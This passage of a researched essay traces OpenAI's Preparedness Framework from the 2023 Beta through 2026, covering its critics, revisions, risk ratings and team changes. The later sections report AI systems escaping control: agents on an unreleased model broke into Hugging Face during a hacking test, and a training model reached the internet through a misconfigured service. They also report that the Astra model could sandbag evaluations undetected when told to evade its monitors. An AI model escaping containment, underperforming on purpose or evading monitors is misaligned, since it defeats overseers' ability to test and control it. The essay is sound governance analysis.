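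Mowshowitz objected even more strongly to counting safeguards once a model is "critical". He argued that nobody knows whether training such a model is safe in itself, so OpenAI should stop before reaching that level. At this level, the Beta also requires "dependable evidence" that the model won't start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to, but it doesn't specify what would count as such evidence. Nobody had a reliable method for producing it in December 2023, so this requirement could turn out to be the strictest in the framework or have no practical effect.

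Critics also found the tests vague. Mowshowitz asked how many people a model would have to persuade, of what, and under what conditions, before it became a "country-wide change agent". He mentioned a biologist who thought the proposed CBRN evaluations were nonsense, but he thought this criticism too harsh for a document that wasn't yet meant to be a usable laboratory procedure. That is a reasonable defence of a beta, but the definitions of the levels contain only two numerical benchmarks, both offered as examples, and the scorecard that should have supplied the rest was a template. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI said it was adopting the framework immediately, and wondered what it was doing in the meantime.

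Press coverage focused most on who could stop a release, a month after the fight over Altman. Bloomberg put the board's power to overrule the CEO in its headline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* doubted that the board would use this power, because the new directors were friendlier to him. According to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, Madry was one of a small group of leaders who quit when the board fired Altman and came back when he did. Madry said he believed the board took the risks of AI seriously.

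Mowshowitz thought the whole structure lacked vetoes. He wanted a risky step to require approval from the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. He compared OpenAI's plan to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but couldn't prevent. Under the Beta, leadership can decide whether to proceed or stop without the advisory group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". That rule has a decent reason behind it, since a committee that can delay any decision can also delay an emergency shutdown. But OpenAI could have let the leadership stop a model alone while requiring the group's consent to proceed.

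OpenAI's leadership can also approve changes to the framework, including its thresholds, though the board can reverse those decisions. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to require board approval for changes to its policy. An OpenAI CEO determined to release a "high" model could therefore redefine "high" instead of breaking the rule against releasing one, and the board would have to notice and intervene to stop this.

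Outside audits might have made up for some of this. OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would check its evaluations and safeguards, either by repeating the tests or by reviewing the methods. The advisory group would decide how often to hold these audits, and the leadership or the board could request one. OpenAI set no minimum frequency for audits, although it recommended safety drills at least once a year.

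Both of OpenAI's example scenarios make the audit conditional on finding competent auditors. OpenAI was honest to include this condition, given how few people had experience testing models for catastrophic risks. But the condition made the outside check much weaker than the proof of safety that Bengio and Russell had wanted from developers. OpenAI did not specify whether it would have to delay a model if it couldn't find an auditor.

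## What became of the promises, 2024 to 2026

### The first results

The Preparedness Challenge was the first of these efforts to produce results. OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of possible damage. The winning ideas included triggering a financial crisis in a strategically important country, crashing planes by accessing their radio frequencies, and tampering with a patient's medication doses.

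OpenAI had asked the public for dangers it might have overlooked. About 70% of entrants stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in radicalising others online or swaying politics, a danger already at the top of OpenAI's own list. Persuasion is probably the easiest misuse of a chatbot to imagine, so the number of entries about it doesn't show that it is the greatest danger. OpenAI said it was studying the subject and would share more soon.

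OpenAI's first published risk ratings were for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. At the time it said only that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any category. It published the details in August in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" on cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. The model barely reached "medium" on persuasion, because its written arguments did better than human ones in three of twelve comparisons.

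OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six models and products for which the company had published evaluation findings by April 2025. That is a reasonable record on Madry's promise to build evaluations, although OpenAI published the GPT-4o findings three months after it released the model.

In July 2024, after Madry had run the Preparedness team for about nine months, OpenAI moved him to a research job on AI reasoning. Altman said that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over Preparedness as part of unifying the company's safety work. In April 2025, The Decoder described Johannes Heidecke as chief of preparedness when he defended OpenAI against reports that it had cut its safety reviews short. He said automated testing had helped the company strike "a good balance".

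### What Congress did

In May 2024 the four senators who hosted the forums published a roadmap for AI policy. They wanted companies to test their systems in detail for possible harms and to withhold any system that could not meet industry standards. They also supported work on standard testing methods, including red-teaming and commercial audits.

They left open whether the law should require tests before release and encouraged the Senate's committees to develop a framework specifying which circumstances would justify such a requirement.

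Five other senators (Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King) wrote to Altman with more pointed questions on 22 July 2024, after reports that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o. They asked how OpenAI would meet its voluntary commitments to the White House, whether it would keep a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the government's AI Safety Institute early access, which no law required it to do.

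Congress does not appear to have passed a binding law on catastrophic AI risk by December 2026. In May of that year, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complied with new legal requirements. It named California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The document is separate from the company's Preparedness Framework, which may use a different definition of catastrophic risk and covers practices that go beyond the law.

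### The four areas of risk after April 2025

OpenAI replaced the Beta on 15 April 2025. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept the dollar figure for catastrophe but replaced the Beta's "many" victims with the death or grave injury of thousands. Of the four areas Madry described to the senators, only cybersecurity stayed on the list intact.

| Area in Madry's statement | Status from April 2025 |
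|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| CBRN | OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks. It moved nuclear and radiological ones to a research list. |
| Model autonomy | OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement. It moved long-range autonomy and self-copying to the research list. |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which it failed. The last is the most likely, because propaganda usually works slowly and its targets can respond. But an election won by manipulation is hard to rerun, and in the Beta OpenAI had imagined a model that could change the direction of a whole country.

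OpenAI said many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with its own part through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. None of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

### What "high" and "critical" now require

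OpenAI also dropped the levels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work. But "medium" had been the highest level at which it would release a model.

The two remaining levels measure only what a model can do. OpenAI decides separately whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "high" capability needs such safeguards before release, and tight security while OpenAI develops it. A model with "critical" capability needs the safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership keep their roles, and a board safety committee oversees the decisions.

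OpenAI now lists trusted access as one type of safeguard and says explicitly that reducing risk usually doesn't require reducing capability, which clears up the Beta's confusion about restricted access. But it has replaced a named limit, "medium", with the word "sufficiently", which the advisory group and the leadership can interpret as they see fit.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another company releases a system with "high" or "critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it would have to remain more protective than the competitor. Madry's baselines were supposed to depend on the results of OpenAI's own tests, but under this provision they can also depend on what a competitor does.

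### The first "high" models

OpenAI first treated a model as "high" in biology and chemistry in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that the company had set out its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold.

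Three months later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls. The corporation's directors must normally balance shareholders' interests against its mission, but the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general that they would consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Madry's claim of a primary duty to humanity therefore now holds most clearly on those issues.

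Cybersecurity came next. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though its new models could reach "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). It also announced a council of outside security specialists to advise its teams. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In both cases OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it had proof of danger, which is what Madry had meant by being proactive.

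### A "critical" model

In July 2026, while taking a hacking test, OpenAI agents running on an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its research systems from running code or reaching the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release.

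On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, and said its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It had also built a new monitoring system. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

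On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its experts had directed the model to attack a well-defended web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

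The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It reserved the most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws, a drawback OpenAI accepted. For everyone else, the company relied on refusals, automatic filters and monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left the filters and monitoring to stop roughly one attempt in twelve.

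OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the most worrying finding, that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught when testers told it to evade its monitors. OpenAI had not found the model doing this unprompted, and rated it better aligned than Sol overall. But Madry's whole plan depended on capability evaluations, which are much less useful if a model can deliberately lower its score without being caught.

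### Astra and the rule of December 2023

OpenAI's release of Astra, a model rated "critical", did not necessarily break the Beta's rule that only models at "medium" or below could be released. That rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while Astra's rating describes its ability before them. The Beta would have permitted the release if safeguards had brought the risk down two levels. OpenAI no longer publishes a post-mitigation level, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards did this.

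The definition of "critical" had changed too. In the Beta, one route to that level was to find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025 it has been enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system are good evidence that it meets the new wording, but far too little to show that it would have met the old. The second route, carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal, remains, but OpenAI's summary of why Astra qualified follows the first. If OpenAI had kept the 2023 wording, it might have rated Astra only "high". Mowshowitz had asked for this sort of change in 2023, and in this case it made the framework stricter.

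The 2025 rule is the harder test. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a "critical" model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a "critical" standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it published no update before Astra appeared. It paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls, which it described in blog posts. Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule depends on whether those posts count as specifying a standard. They probably do on a generous reading, but that would mean OpenAI set the standard and judged its own model against it within the same few weeks.

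Events also differed from the Beta's worked example, in which the Preparedness team forecasts a "critical" model six months ahead. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that its evidence came from the previous few days and that it had reached its conclusion the night before, and it mentioned no earlier forecast for Astra. Madry had promised the senators forecasts so that safeguards would be ready in advance, but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its safeguards.

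### Who runs Preparedness now

Preparedness changed leaders again in February 2026, when Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic to run the team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Heidecke, by then head of safety, was leaving in July as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president.

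In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

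Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate risks, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI did not name a head of Preparedness in its reply, and nobody appears to have taken Madry's old title since. Jain is the most senior person OpenAI has publicly linked to the work. The arrangement may suit specialists, but it is not the single team Madry described to the senators.

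### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI put it more mildly that day: "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". It does not appear to have released a third version by early December 2026.

OpenAI did publish several related documents. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October around five values, including human agency. This is relevant to persuasion because OpenAI now wants its models to help people make their own decisions, but the Model Spec sets out how models should behave and does not replace the framework's thresholds.

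On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This goes further than Madry's statement did.

Two days later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The company now also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The Safety Advisory Group still exists, but OpenAI wrote only that it "may" review these decisions. The company also confirmed that it had held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

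The same publication covered a second escape. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured network service, and that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. This was OpenAI's second pause that summer, and both came after a model had already escaped.

A company that pauses falls behind if its rivals carry on. OpenAI gave this as a reason for common standards on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by how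 accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal is addressed to other developers and does not yet bind anyone, including OpenAI.
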